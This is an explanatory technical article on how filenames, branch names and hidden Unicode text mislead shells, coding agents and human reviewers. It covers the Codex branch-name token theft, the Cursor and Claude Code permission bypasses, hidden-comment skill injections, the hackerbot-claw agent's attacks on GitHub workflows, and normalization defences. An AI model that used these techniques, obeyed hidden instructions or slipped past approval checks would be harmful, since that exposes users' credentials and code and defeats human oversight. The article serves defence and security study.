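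Linux and most other Unix-like systems allow any byte in a filename except the slash, which separates the folders in a path, and the null byte, which marks the end of the text. A name can therefore begin with a hyphen or contain line breaks, tabs, shell metacharacters and bytes that aren't valid UTF-8, as the programmer David A. Wheeler points out in *Filenames and Pathnames in Shell*.

The system attaches no meaning to the other bytes, so people could name files in their own languages long before Unicode was common. But every program must therefore handle names its author didn't anticipate.

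Wheeler's *Fixing Unix/Linux/POSIX Filenames* (2009) describes the problems this freedom causes. A proposal to the Austin Group, which maintains the POSIX standard for Unix-like systems, would have kept names with control characters, such as tabs and line breaks, out of folder listings, but the standard never went that far. Wheeler explained on the oss-sec mailing list (2025) that POSIX now makes these names easier to handle, but neither forbids them nor requires systems to accept them. He has drafted a Linux module that would by default refuse new names with control characters, a leading hyphen, a trailing space or invalid UTF-8.

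### How a shell misreads a name

A shell such as Bash, the usual one on Linux, processes a command in stages. It first splits the line into words at the spaces and looks for symbols that separate commands, such as the ampersand, ignoring any spaces or symbols inside quotation marks. It then replaces each variable with its value and each embedded command with that command's output. If the results aren't in quotation marks, it splits them into words too. Next, it treats asterisks, question marks and square brackets as patterns and substitutes the names of any matching files. Finally, it starts the program and passes it a list of arguments. The program itself determines which of these are options, which are settings such as "number the lines".

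A name can go wrong at several of these stages. The table shows what happens when someone types four harmless names after "cat", a command that prints files, without quotation marks:

| Filename | Result | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| annual report.txt | cat looks for two files, "annual" and "report.txt" | Quote the name |
| R&D notes.txt | The shell runs cat on "R", then tries to run a program called "D" | Quote the name |
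| draft[1].txt | cat prints draft1.txt instead, if that file exists | Quote the name |
| -n | cat numbers the lines of its output | Put "./" or an end-of-options marker before the name |

Errors caused by square brackets are easy to overlook because the command succeeds with the wrong file. Web projects often have brackets in their filenames. Next.js, a popular framework, uses them for pages whose address varies, as in [id].js. If an agent prints that file without quoting its name, Bash will substitute d.js if d.js exists.

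The hyphen example is Wheeler's, and Webster (2009) reprinted it on the website Linux Today. In that version, the user types "cat *" to print every file in the folder. The shell replaces the asterisk with the filenames, including "-n", so cat receives an option the user never typed.

Quotation marks don't solve this problem, because the shell removes them before cat receives the name. Many programs accept two hyphens as an end-of-options marker and treat everything after it as a name. But emk (2009), commenting on Wheeler's essay at the Linux news site LWN, warned that some commands don't support the marker. Putting "./", which means "in this folder", before the name works more widely because the argument no longer begins with a hyphen, but it works for files and not for branch names.

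The null byte is a safe separator for lists of filenames because no filename can contain one. Line breaks are unsafe because a name may include them. Wheeler noted in a discussion on Openwall (2024) that many systems had long supported this null separator in "find", which lists files, and "xargs", which passes the list to another command, but that POSIX added it only in 2024.

Even this method can run a command on the wrong file. According to the standard, if find stops partway through a name, xargs may treat the fragment as a complete path, so a command meant for "reports-old" could run on "reports". Letting find start the command itself avoids this problem because the name never passes through a list that could be cut short.

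### Argument lists in place of shell strings

A harness can avoid most of these errors by not using a shell. Programming languages generally let it give the operating system a list containing the program and each argument separately, instead of giving a shell the whole command as one string. In the list, "annual report.txt" is a single item, and nothing splits it, matches it against other files or searches it for commands. A name with a leading hyphen still needs the marker or "./", because the program that receives it may read it as an option.

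Putting quotation marks around a name pasted into a shell string is less reliable. The name may contain a quotation mark that ends the quoted part early, and Bash runs commands embedded inside double quotation marks. A programmer who must use a shell can put the name in a variable and quote the variable. Bash looks for commands before it inserts the variable's value, so it doesn't run any in the name.

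Many coding agents also let the model write shell commands directly. The harness then receives the whole command as one string and can't easily separate the filename from the rest, so the model has to quote the filename correctly. A separate tool for reading files avoids this problem if it takes the path as its own field and opens the file without a shell.

### The Codex branch name

The security company BeyondTrust reported on 30 March 2026 that OpenAI's Codex had passed an unchecked branch name to a shell. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI Codex vulnerability enabled GitHub token theft via command injection, report finds* (2026) explains that Codex's cloud service runs each task in an isolated environment called a container. The container downloads a copy of the repository using a GitHub access token, a temporary key that lets Codex act for the user.

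According to SC Media's *OpenAI fixes Codex flaw that could lead to GitHub token theft*, the Codex container ran any Bash commands in the branch name while downloading the repository. The GitHub token was available in plain text at that point, so a command could send it to an attacker. This happened during setup, before the model could have refused. GitHub's ban on spaces in branch names didn't prevent this, because a shell has other ways to separate words.

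BeyondTrust described two ways to reach a victim. An attacker who could create a branch in a shared repository could wait for a colleague to run Codex on it. This was more likely if the attacker made it the default branch, which tools open when no other branch is specified. Alternatively, someone could mention @codex in a comment on a proposed change from the malicious branch. Codex would then start a container to review the code, exposing a token that belonged to Codex's GitHub installation rather than to the user.

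The user's token could give an attacker access to much more than one project. Kinnaird McQuade of BeyondTrust, quoted by The Hacker News (2026), said it gave read and write access to "a victim's entire codebase". The tokens expired quickly, which limited the danger, but SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability in OpenAI Codex Allowed GitHub Token Compromise* reports that the researchers automated the attack and could compromise several users of one repository.

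The researchers also hid the command from the user. The branch name began with "main", the usual name for a project's principal branch, followed by a long row of ideographic spaces, which are wide blank characters normally found in Chinese and Japanese text. The spaces left only "main" visible in Codex's interface. Without them, the attack would have been easier to notice, but Codex would still have run the command.

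Published accounts disagree about when OpenAI repaired the flaw. The Hacker News says OpenAI had patched it as of 5 February 2026, while SC Media puts the full repair in January. A summary of BeyondTrust's timeline by hasamba, in *AI Security*, helps reconcile them:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 December 2025 | BeyondTrust reported the flaw |
| 23 December 2025 | OpenAI released a first fix |
| 22 January 2026 | OpenAI fixed the way a branch name could escape into the shell |
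| 30 January 2026 | OpenAI strengthened its shell protections and reduced the tokens' access |
| 5 February 2026 | OpenAI classified the flaw as critical and permitted publication |

Hackread's *OpenAI Codex Vulnerability Allowed Attackers to Steal GitHub Tokens* also gives 5 February as the date of the severity rating, and says OpenAI had the stronger protections in place by 30 January. The last repair was therefore on 30 January. The Hacker News's wording is true because the flaw was gone by 5 February, but OpenAI didn't fix it that day. The additional shell fixes in January suggest that the December fix was incomplete.

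A later Codex flaw also involved Git commands. According to Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) OpenAI Codex Improper Neutralization of Control Sequences Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026), opening a malicious folder could let an attacker run code because Codex didn't properly neutralise control sequences in the commands' arguments. The advisory doesn't say whether a file or branch name carried the attack. OpenAI received the report in June 2026 and has since issued an update.

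### Two attacks on real projects

In February 2026, before BeyondTrust published its finding, a GitHub account called hackerbot-claw was already using file and branch names to attack public projects. The account described itself as an autonomous security research agent running on Claude Opus 4.5. In *hackerbot-claw*, a report from the security company StepSecurity, Sharma (2026) dates the campaign from 21 February to 2 March.

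The two attacks described here targeted GitHub Actions workflows, which are scripts that GitHub runs automatically, for example when someone proposes a change or posts a comment. The attacker was apparently an AI agent in both cases, but an ordinary script ran the commands. The attacks are therefore evidence of how dangerous a name can be in a shell, but not of how often coding agents make this mistake.

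GitHub workflows can contain placeholders for details such as a branch name. GitHub replaces the placeholder with the actual name before the shell receives the script, so the name becomes part of the program and the shell can't distinguish an attacker's text from the project's own. Datadog Security Labs says that most engineers check untrusted input carefully in applications but often less carefully in workflow files.

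One target was microsoft/ai-discovery-agent. The attacker proposed a one-character change, hid the attack in the branch name, and then posted a comment that started a code-formatting workflow. One step in that workflow was supposed to save the branch name to a file. According to Sharma, that step took 2 minutes and 38 seconds instead of a few milliseconds, and a later workflow failed because the saved name was corrupted.

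Sharma concludes that the attacker's command probably ran. A delay could have other causes, but the corrupted name makes an accident less likely, because a shell that runs an embedded command replaces that command with its output. Neither the delay nor the corrupted name is evidence of what the command did afterwards.

The other target was Datadog's datadog-iac-scanner. Sharma again rated the attack a likely success, and Datadog's own investigation confirmed that it succeeded. *When an AI agent came knocking* (Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper) explains that the workflow listed the documentation files in a proposed change and pasted their names into a Bash script. The script put the list in quotation marks, but Bash still ran the command in the attacker's filename.

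The first attempt failed. The attacker proposed the change at 5:26:25 UTC on 27 February, and the workflow ran the faulty command 17 seconds later. Datadog's automated reviewer, which uses a language model to find malicious changes, raised an alert 16 seconds after that, too late to prevent the command from running.

The attacker tried again 18 minutes later, and this time the command worked, letting them add a new branch and a harmless commit to the repository. The workflow had write access to the repository because it normally updated files. Datadog's wider rules prevented the attacker from changing the main branch or version tags, and Hamsen and colleagues found that no critical secrets were at risk.

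Datadog merged a fix at 16:28 UTC. By its own timeline, that was about 11 hours after the first attempt, though Sharma says it took less than nine. According to Sharma, the fix let only the project's members and owners start the workflow, reduced the permissions of eight workflow files and replaced the placeholders with environment variables. These variables keep the name outside the script, so the shell doesn't search the name for commands. The script still has to quote the variable, or the shell may split the name or treat it as a pattern.

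*Active Exploitation of Weak GitHub Actions Configurations* (Robinson, 2026), an advisory from the Open Source Security Foundation, also recommends environment variables. It adds that projects should validate names before using them and give workflows as few permissions as possible. At Datadog, the attacker could run a command, but limited permissions prevented changes to the released software.

A ban on unusual characters would not have stopped the attack. The malicious filename contained only visible ASCII characters and no spaces, so even Wheeler's proposed Linux module, with its default settings, would have accepted it.

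About two hours after the filename attack, the same account tried ordinary prompt injection on another Datadog repository, where Claude was sorting bug reports. Claude recognised both attempts and continued with its task. The shell, however, runs whatever its syntax rules identify as a command, without checking whether a filename looks suspicious.

### When two names open the same file

A name can also direct software to the wrong file without running a command. File systems, which organise stored files, differ in whether they treat two spellings as the same name. Windows and macOS ignore letter case by default, so Notes.txt and notes.txt are the same file, but on Linux they are usually separate files.

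Unicode normalization creates a similar difference. The letter é can be a single code point, U+00E9, or an e followed by an accent, U+0301. macOS treats the two versions as one filename, while Linux usually treats them as two. HFS+, an older Mac file system, also ignored certain invisible characters, so adding one to a name didn't change which file it opened.

A safety check can fail when it compares filenames by different rules than the file system does. Suppose a program protects notes.txt by blocking requests for that exact name. On a Mac, a request for Notes.txt passes the check and still opens the protected file. If the program ignored case everywhere, it might treat two separate files on Linux as the same file. Normalization can convert some different spellings to the same form, but no single rule matches every file system.

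### Git's flaw in 2014

This problem arose in Git in December 2014. Git keeps a project's settings in a hidden folder called .git, and some of those settings can make Git run commands. A downloaded repository must therefore not be able to supply its own .git folder. Git already blocked that name, but a repository could contain a folder called .Git. On a file system that ignores case, .Git and .git are the same folder, so downloading the project would overwrite the user's real settings.

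The US National Vulnerability Database entry *CVE-2014-9390* lists two other ways to disguise the name. One used an invisible character that HFS+ ignored, and the other used a short name, an abbreviated alias that Windows can create for a file or folder. Any of the three disguises could let a malicious Git server run commands on the victim's computer. The flaw also affected Mercurial, a rival to Git, as well as Apple's Xcode and several programming libraries.

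Two Mercurial developers, Matt Mackall and Augie Fackler, reported the problem, according to Git's release notes. The fixed version rejects .git in any mix of upper and lower case on every operating system. It also rejects the Windows aliases and the names with ignored characters on systems where they are dangerous, and users on other systems can turn on the same checks.

This leaves a gap for someone who uses an unusual combination, such as a Mac with a Windows-formatted drive. When a participant on the Git mailing list raised that case during work on the fix, another replied that Git's checks during normal use depend on the operating system, but its separate tool for checking a repository warns about names that are dangerous on either file system, whatever the platform. Hosting services can use the tool to reject a dangerous repository before anyone downloads it, even if the service runs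 on Linux.

### The same mistake in Cursor

Eleven years later, Cursor made a similar mistake with the files that control its agent. One of these, .cursor/mcp.json, lists external tools for Cursor to start. An attacker who changes this file may be able to run a program on the user's computer, so Cursor asks for confirmation before its agent edits the file.

Brett Gustafson of the AI security company Lakera found that Cursor checked for the exact spelling of the protected path. If the agent wrote to the same path with different capitalization, Cursor treated the file as unprotected and didn't ask the user for approval. Windows or macOS then opened the protected file, and Cursor loaded the attacker's settings. An unnecessary "./" in the middle of the path had the same effect.

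Unlike the Codex attack, this one depended on the model following the attacker's instructions. MITRE's *Cursor IDE* (2025), the official record of CVE-2025-59944, says the attacker needed a prompt injection to make the agent change the file. The confirmation step should have let the user stop the change, but the faulty comparison bypassed it. The record rates the flaw's severity 8.1 out of 10 and lists versions up to 1.6.23 as affected. When the record appeared on 3 October 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA knew of no exploitation.

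Cursor 1.7 closed the gap Gustafson had found by converting paths to a standard form and ignoring case when comparing them, but it didn't cover every way to spell a path. GCVE's *Cursor's Sensitive File Modification can Lead to NTFS Path Quirks* (2025), published a month later, describes a way around the protection using peculiarities of NTFS, the main Windows file system. The flaw affected versions up to 1.7.44, and Cursor fixed it in version 2.0. The record doesn't specify the peculiarities, but Git had dealt with Windows aliases in 2014, so there was a clear precedent for checking more than letter case.

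Cursor's command-line agent also had the capital-letter flaw. GCVE's *Cursor CLI Agent* (2025) says Cursor had written a fix by 3 October but had not yet released it. The editor and the command-line agent evidently didn't share one reliable check.

Lakera concludes that an agent's safeguards should consider the intent behind an action as well as the filename. This could help when an attacker finds a dangerous file that nobody thought to protect. But judging intent is much harder than working out which file an agent is about to change. A confirmation prompt should not depend on a model's judgement when the operating system can identify the file directly.

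### Checking the file instead of its spelling

Standardising the spelling isn't enough, because a symbolic link, a small file that points to another file, can have a name completely unlike its target's. GCVE's *Claude Code has Permission Deny Bypass Through Symbolic Links* (2026) reports that Claude Code could read a file the user had forbidden by going through a link. The harness checked the link's path against the user's rules but didn't apply the rule for the target file. Anthropic has fixed the flaw.

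A safer check follows any links and uses the operating system to find which file the path opens. Most systems give each stored file an identifying number, unique within its disk or partition. If the requested file and the protected file have the same number on the same disk or partition, they are the same file, even if their names differ. This check also handles differences in letter case, ignored characters and Windows aliases, because the file system has already applied its own naming rules.

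New files are harder to check because a file that doesn't exist has no number to compare. Cursor's flaw let an attacker add a settings file as well as overwrite one. A harness can instead check the folder that will hold the new file and, if that folder is protected, require approval for anything created there. If the folder is also new, the harness can create it empty and then look up the protected folder's usual name. If the file system returns the new folder, the two names are equivalent, and the agent needs approval before writing anything inside it.

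Another program could also replace a file with a link after the harness checks the path but before it reopens the file to write. The harness should open the file once without changing it, check which file it has opened, and write through the same file handle, so that a link created later can't redirect the edit.

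## What does the person see when reviewing or approving the agent's work?

A harness can identify a file without anyone reading its name. Many other safeguards depend on a person, who may review a project before an agent uses it, approve the agent's actions and check the finished code. That person relies on an editor, a website, a terminal or an approval prompt, and each of these can display something different from the text that reaches the agent:

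| Where the person looks | What the person sees | What reaches the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Source file in VS Code | The text, with marks on many invisible and look-alike characters | All the stored characters |
| Markdown file in VS Code | The text, without these marks by default | All the stored characters |
| Markdown preview | Formatted text without HTML comments | The unformatted text, including comments |
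| File on GitHub | The text, with a warning if it contains bidi or hidden characters | All the stored characters |
| Diff on GitHub (old and new lines compared) | Two lines that can look identical if only a look-alike letter has changed | Two different letters |
| Terminal running Claude Code | The name of each file the agent reads | The contents of the file |
| Branch selector in Codex, before the 2026 fix | "main", if blank characters pushed the rest out of view | The whole branch name |
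| Approval prompt | The action the agent proposes | The action, and all the text that led the model to propose it |

The right-hand column assumes that the harness doesn't clean the text first, as Amp's apparently now does.

Terminals treat certain control codes as commands to change colours, move the cursor or erase text, so a program's output can look different on the screen from the text the model receives.

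### What VS Code marks

In response to Trojan Source, VS Code began to display bidirectional control characters by default, according to the release notes in Visual Studio Code's *October 2021 (version 1.62)* (2021). The next version also highlighted uncommon invisible characters and characters that resemble ASCII ones. Visual Studio Code's *November 2021 (version 1.63)* (2021) warns that the highlighting won't catch every deception, because the result depends on the user's font and language settings and the editor identifies look-alikes by rules of thumb.

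The same release notes recommend reviewing source code in Restricted Mode, where VS Code highlights every non-ASCII character. According to the documentation page *Workspace Trust*, VS Code opens unfamiliar folders in this mode, and agents won't run there. A developer can therefore inspect a new project with the strictest highlighting, but must leave Restricted Mode before using an agent. Files that arrive after that, such as a colleague's latest changes, get only the weaker highlighting.

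In early 2022 the developers reduced the highlighting because it marked too many harmless characters. According to Visual Studio Code's *February 2022 (version 1.65)* (2022), the editor stopped marking a look-alike in a non-ASCII word if the word also contained a character that couldn't be mistaken for an ASCII one. A Russian word containing "ж" is plainly Russian, so the editor no longer marks its "о". The Cyrillic letter in the fake sayHello should still stand out, because the letters around it are Latin. The stray Latin O in the Russian class name probably would not, because VS Code looks for characters that resemble ASCII letters, and this O is an ASCII letter.

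The largest gap for people who use agents is in Markdown, a simple way to format text. VS Code doesn't highlight invisible or deceptive characters in Markdown documents by default, according to its November 2021 release notes. This avoids many false alarms, since ordinary prose often contains curly quotation marks and foreign words. However, AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md and SKILL.md are all Markdown files, so the highlighting is off in the files where a hidden instruction would have the most authority. Users can turn it on for Markdown, but they have to know that it is off. The skill that Rehberger altered for Embrace The Red was one of these files.

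### What GitHub marks

GitHub began warning about bidirectional characters on 31 October 2021, just before Trojan Source became public. GitHub's *Warning about bidirectional Unicode text* (2021) tells people they can ignore the warning if they used the characters intentionally and correctly. That is sensible advice for someone who wrote the file in Hebrew or Arabic, but a reviewer may not know what the author intended.

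In May 2025, GitHub extended this warning to other hidden text, which it said could be interpreted differently from how it looks, "especially by AI". In both announcements, GitHub advises opening the file in an editor that reveals the characters, such as VS Code, and checking that they are necessary. This could falsely reassure someone reviewing a Markdown instruction file, because VS Code may not mark the characters there. GitHub's banner now covers both kinds of character and has a button to show hidden ones, so the editor may be unnecessary.

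The 2025 announcement doesn't specifically mention the page for reviewing a proposed change, where a maintainer would most need the warning. Pillar's hidden text had also been invisible on that page.

Neither warning covers look-alike letters, so neither would have flagged the altered web address in curl's exercise. On 16 May 2025, the day curl's post appeared, GitHub said it had raised the problem internally as a security issue and was working on a fix. Gitea, another code-hosting system, already highlighted such substitutions, according to curl, so a website can warn reviewers about look-alikes without blocking the change.

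A GitHub diff can also hide what a character used to be. Microsoft's developer blog compares how several tools display a pound sign that changes from an older encoding to UTF-8. One tool shows the old byte's value. GitHub reads the file as UTF-8 and shows a generic replacement symbol instead, so the reviewer can see that the character changed but not what it was before.

### Comments that disappear in a Markdown preview

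Text can be invisible to a reviewer even if every character in it is an ordinary letter. Markdown files can contain HTML comments, which are notes that appear in the source text but not on the formatted page. Since November 2021, VS Code has let users set all Markdown files to open as formatted previews, and those who do won't see the comments unless they switch to the source.

An agent normally receives the source. In *When Skills Lie* (2026), Wang, Ma and colleagues at Shandong University tested whether a hidden comment in a skill could influence DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.5-Air. The user asked the model to format some code with the tool described in the skill. One version of the skill was clean, and the other ended with a comment containing instructions to list the computer's environment variables (settings that often include passwords), read files containing credentials and send data to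 an outside address.

The test had three conditions. With the clean skill, both models only asked for the code or its location. With the hidden comment, both proposed at least one of the attacker's actions. The third condition kept the comment but added an instruction to treat skills as untrusted, protect sensitive data and report anything suspicious. Neither model then followed the comment, and both told the user about it.

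These results show that the attack can work, but not how often, because Wang and colleagues report only a yes or no for each model in each condition. They counted an attack as successful if the output named one of three sensitive tools, whether or not anything ran. The third condition also included rules that blocked dangerous tool calls, though the models' replies suggest that the added instruction was enough to change what they proposed. The researchers didn't test whether people notice the comments. They argue that reviewers would miss them because of how HTML is displayed.

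A comment made of ordinary letters is easier to find than tag characters because a person can see it by reading the source text or a diff, though highlighting unusual Unicode characters won't expose it. Nakibly and Babo found 43 cases on GitHub, which suggests that this concealment may still be good enough for attackers. A comment in an instruction file may also reach the model without the user opening the file. According to the security company Prompt Security, VS Code includes AGENTS.md in every chat request by default.

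### GlassWorm

Criminals have used invisible characters to attack developers, though not to steer their coding agents. In October 2025 Koi Security discovered GlassWorm, malware hidden in extensions that add features to VS Code and similar editors. Koi's list of infected extensions includes 13 from Open VSX, an open extension registry, and one from Microsoft's marketplace. Endor Labs' *Invisible Threats and the Blind Spots of Security* reports that they were downloaded more than 35,000 times in total, though fewer people may have run the malware.

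GlassWorm stole developers' passwords and access tokens, targeted 49 cryptocurrency wallet extensions and gave the attackers remote control of infected computers. The stolen credentials let the attackers put the malware into more extensions and packages, which is why Koi calls it a worm.

Endor Labs opened one of the malicious files in VS Code and in a hex editor, a program that shows the numerical value of each byte. VS Code seemed to show nothing where the 6,492 characters of hidden code were, while the hex editor showed all the bytes. Koi told SecurityWeek that a reviewer would see blank lines or spaces.

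The hidden characters in that file were variation selectors. VS Code was supposed to highlight uncommon invisible characters, but variation selectors are common in emoji, which may explain why it did not highlight them. Other GlassWorm code used private-use characters, like those in MITRE's example.

A conventional program in the extension converted the invisible characters into JavaScript and ran it. A careful reviewer could have noticed this converter in the macOS version, where it was readable code that processed an apparently empty piece of text. On Windows and Linux, it was a compiled program, which is much harder to inspect. A hidden instruction for a coding agent may leave even less evidence, because some models can read tag characters without a converter.

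Open VSX declared the incident closed on 21 October, but Koi Security (2025) found three more infected extensions on 6 November. These had been downloaded about 9,700 times, which Koi describes as roughly 10,000 additional infections. The attackers had also left their server partly exposed, and Koi found an incomplete list of victims on it, including dozens of developers and organisations and a government body in the Middle East. That list is better evidence of harm than the download count.

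By then the malware had also reached GitHub projects. Koi cites the security company Aikido, which reported on 31 October that attackers were hiding code in commits that otherwise looked like normal work on each project. The visible changes appeared to be AI-generated. Koi says invisible code "bypasses all code review", but the reports don't show how many people reviewed these files before the malware spread.

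### Seeing a mark without understanding it

Even when an editor marks a suspicious character, the reader has to work out what the mark means. In *Why some characters are marked out?*, a thread on Cursor's forum, a user translating a game asked why the editor had highlighted certain letters, which looked to them like search results. Someone replied that the letters differed from UTF-8 and suggested turning the highlighting off. That explanation was wrong, because UTF-8 can represent any Unicode character. The editor had highlighted the letters because they resembled other characters.

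Mathematicians who use the proof-checking language Lean have had similar trouble because their files are full of unusual symbols. After VS Code put orange boxes around common mathematical symbols, Halonen (2024), in *VSCode unicode characters highlight box*, also recommended disabling the look-alike warnings. These were reasonable reactions to false alarms, but someone who turns the warnings off for every project will also miss a real attack. It would be safer to exempt individual characters, which VS Code allows.

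Bitbucket, Jira and Confluence highlight bidi characters and show a message explaining the highlight when the user holds the pointer over one. According to Atlassian, the mobile versions highlight the characters but don't show the message.

Some tools replace a suspicious character with its code point. The Cyrillic "а" in a disguised "admin" would then appear as U+0430, so the reviewer would not mistake the word for the ordinary one. But they would still need to know that U+0430 is a Cyrillic letter and decide whether it belonged there. If the tool replaced every non-ASCII character, a Russian comment would become a string of code points, and a suspicious character would be easy to miss among them.

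For hidden sentences, showing the decoded text is more useful than showing the code points. Most people who see a row of code points for tag characters can tell only that something is there. When Rehberger pasted the altered OpenAI skill into a decoding tool, the tool displayed the attacker's instruction in plain English. This works well for tag characters, but a tool can't decode an encoding it doesn't recognise.

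Research on which characters people confuse is mostly about web addresses. *ShamFinder (2019)*, a study of look-alike domain names, asked people to judge pairs of similar characters. Participants found the pairs from the study's automatically generated list more confusing than those from an existing list. A code editor that relies on one published list could therefore miss some of the most deceptive letters. But judging two characters side by side is much easier than noticing one wrong letter in a long file, so the study doesn't show how well a code reviewer would spot them.

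### What approval can and cannot catch

An approval prompt can let the user stop a harmful action even if the instruction behind it is invisible. For example, if hidden text makes an agent propose downloading and running a script from an unfamiliar website, the user may see the command and refuse.

The approval prompt is less useful when the proposed action looks normal, like the setup script in Tenable's Copilot test or the web page in Pillar's demonstration. An attacker can also put a look-alike letter in a command or web address, so the prompt appears to show a familiar destination.

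People seem to rely heavily on what they can see. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. The participants understood agents mainly through visible outputs, changes, logs and displayed reasoning, and were less certain about what happened in the background. When deciding whether to allow an action, they considered its risk, its scope and whether it fitted the task. These criteria are sensible, but an attacker who knows what the agent is likely to be working on can choose an action that seems to meet them.

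Many developers also approve actions without looking closely. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Code review can't make up for this, because a command that reads a password or sends it to a website may leave no trace in the finished code.

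Wu and colleagues found that developers who knew about security incidents or concerning practices were more likely to approve actions this way. This association doesn't show that knowing about incidents makes people careless, since heavy users might both hear about more incidents and face more prompts. The sample wasn't designed to be representative, and the developers reported their own behaviour. An eye-tracking study cited by Salerno and colleagues found that code reviewers' behaviour differed from their stated intentions, so the true rates could be higher or lower.

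Salerno and colleagues also describe an experiment by Yan, in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. Some approved each action, some had a model review the actions, and others wrote rules in advance. The rules blocked fewer actions that exceeded the agent's authority than either alternative did, and a person had explicitly approved most of the actions that exceeded it. Asking people to decide in advance therefore does not easily fix careless approval.

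Neither survey tested prompts containing deceptive characters, so it is unclear how much a more accurate display would help. Salerno and colleagues recommend making important actions easier to review and showing whether the user can undo them. They also warn against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, since a tired user may approve the same request many times without wanting the agent to stop asking. When Wu and colleagues asked what would persuade developers to give agents more autonomy, more than half of the responses were requests for firm limits, visible activity or reversible actions. Firm limits would protect users even after they approved something the screen didn't fully show.

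## Which normalization and filtering defences hold?

Software can automatically convert different encodings of a name to one form, delete invisible characters or warn when two names look alike. These rules don't rely on anyone noticing a suspicious character, but each stops only some of the attacks described so far. A rule that makes a filename safer can also break a program or change the meaning of a Persian word.

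### What the standard forms change

The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of text equivalence. Canonically equivalent text should always look and behave the same, like the two ways of storing é. Compatibility-equivalent text represents the same underlying characters but may look different, like a superscript 5 and an ordinary 5.

NFC deals only with canonical equivalence. It breaks each character into its parts, puts any accents in a fixed order, and recombines the parts where Unicode has a single character for them. NFKC also applies the compatibility rules when it breaks characters up, and recombining doesn't undo those changes, so a superscript 5 becomes a plain 5 and a joined "fi" becomes two letters.

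NFKC_Casefold makes the same changes as NFKC, removes case distinctions, and deletes the characters Unicode classes as default ignorable. Software normally shows nothing for these characters unless it supports their special function. They include tag characters, variation selectors, bidi controls, the zero-width space, the zero-width joiner and the zero-width non-joiner.

To find look-alike letters, the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026) defines a "skeleton", a version of a name that software computes only to compare it with other names. For an ordinary left-to-right name, the steps are:

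1. Split accented characters into letters and accents, a form called NFD.
2. Delete default ignorable characters.
3. Replace each remaining character with its "prototype" from a published table of look-alikes. The prototype of the Cyrillic с, for instance, is the Latin c.
4. Apply NFD again.

If the name contains Hebrew or Arabic letters, the algorithm first puts the characters in the order they appear on screen. Two names are "confusable" if they have the same skeleton.

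### One filename under each rule

Suppose someone names a file "report" but types a Cyrillic о in place of the Latin o and adds a zero-width space after the p. The name looks normal, but it has seven code points where the ordinary word has six. The four rules give these results:

| Rule | Zero-width space | Cyrillic о | Matches the ordinary "report"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFC | Stays | Stays | No |
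| NFKC | Stays | Stays | No |
| NFKC_Casefold | Deleted | Stays | No |
| Skeleton | Deleted | Replaced with a Latin o | Yes |

NFC and NFKC don't change the name because Unicode defines no equivalent for either unusual character. NFKC does convert some look-alikes, such as mathematical bold letters, because Unicode treats them as styled versions of ordinary letters. But it treats the Cyrillic о as a separate letter from another alphabet, even though paultendo found it identical to the Latin o in 44 of the 61 fonts compared.

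The skeleton exposes the disguise only if the software has an ordinary "report" to compare it with. It is also a poor replacement for the filename, because it turns the digit 1 into a lowercase L. A program that renamed files to their skeletons would change "report1" to "reportl" and might overwrite another file with that name. The Unicode Consortium warns that skeletons are not meant for display and can change between Unicode versions. A program that stores them must recompute them after an update. By contrast, text normalized to NFC or NFKC stays normalized in later versions, provided that it contains only characters Unicode had already assigned.

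### Checking the name after changing it

The ideographic space (U+3000) hid the command in the Codex branch name. NFKC converts this character to an ordinary space, and the reference page *Unicode Character " " U+3000 Ideographic Space* lists the conversion as a difference of width.

A program that checks a name before normalizing it can let forbidden characters through. Suppose the program forbids spaces and receives "annual report" with an ideographic space between the words. The name passes the check because it contains no ordinary space. If the program then applies NFKC, the ideographic space becomes an ordinary one, and a shell may split the name in two. NFKC can likewise turn a rotated curly bracket into an ordinary one, which Bash may treat as syntax. The program should therefore normalize first, check the result, and use that result without further changes.

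Joining text can also undo normalization. The Unicode Consortium points out that an "a" and a separate accent are each in NFC, but once joined, they must be replaced by a single character for the text to be in NFC. A program that builds a name from several parts should check the finished name.

Normalization is harder to use when opening an existing file, because Linux stores the exact bytes of a name and a normalized version may not match them. A harness can open the file with the original name and use a normalized copy for comparison. To protect a particular file, it should still check with the operating system which file a path opens.

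### What normalization can break

Every normalization form leaves plain ASCII text unchanged. This is useful for programming languages, but it means normalization does not alter the readable sentence in Tenable's filenames or the command in Datadog's.

NFKC can change the meaning of non-ASCII text. The Unicode Consortium says it "must not be blindly applied to arbitrary text", because it erases distinctions that sometimes matter, especially in mathematics. Leroy and Davis give an example in Python, which treats names as identical if NFKC makes them identical. A function uses a bold italic r for a position in space and a plain r for its length. It appears to return a direction and a strength, but it returns a single number, because Python treats the two letters as the same variable and the second value overwrites the first.

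Even NFC can change how a program behaves. Leroy and Davis describe code with two counters that share a French name containing an é. One name stores the é as a single code point, and the other as an e plus an accent. A language that ignores normalization treats them as separate variables, and the program correctly counts the lines in each document and in total. If the language starts to normalize names, one counter hides the other, so the total is always 0 and the count for each document is doubled. A harness that saved the file in NFC would cause the same fault in a language that ignores normalization.

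Their recommendations therefore depend on whether the language is case-sensitive. A case-sensitive language should compare names in NFC and should not ignore invisible characters. A language that treats "Report" and "report" as the same name should use NFKC_Casefold after splitting accented characters. Neither should silently normalize quoted text inside a program, because that text may have to match a password, a filename or another system's data exactly.

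### Finding look-alikes without flagging every foreign word

Leroy and Davis advise against highlighting every letter that resembles an ASCII one because of "unacceptable false positive rates" in other alphabets. People who write Russian would have to turn the warnings off, although they are among those most likely to type a look-alike by mistake. VS Code ran into this problem and reduced its highlighting in 2022.

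A more selective check looks for alphabets mixed within one part of a name. Programmers often combine English abbreviations with words in their own language, as in the Russian class name that begins with "HTTP". The check splits names where capitals or punctuation mark a new word, then examines each part. The correct class name passes because "HTTP" is entirely Latin and the Russian word is entirely Cyrillic. The check flags the version with the stray Latin O because its Russian word mixes the two alphabets and looks the same as an all-Cyrillic word. The disguised "report" would also fail, even in a folder with no ordinary "report" for comparison.

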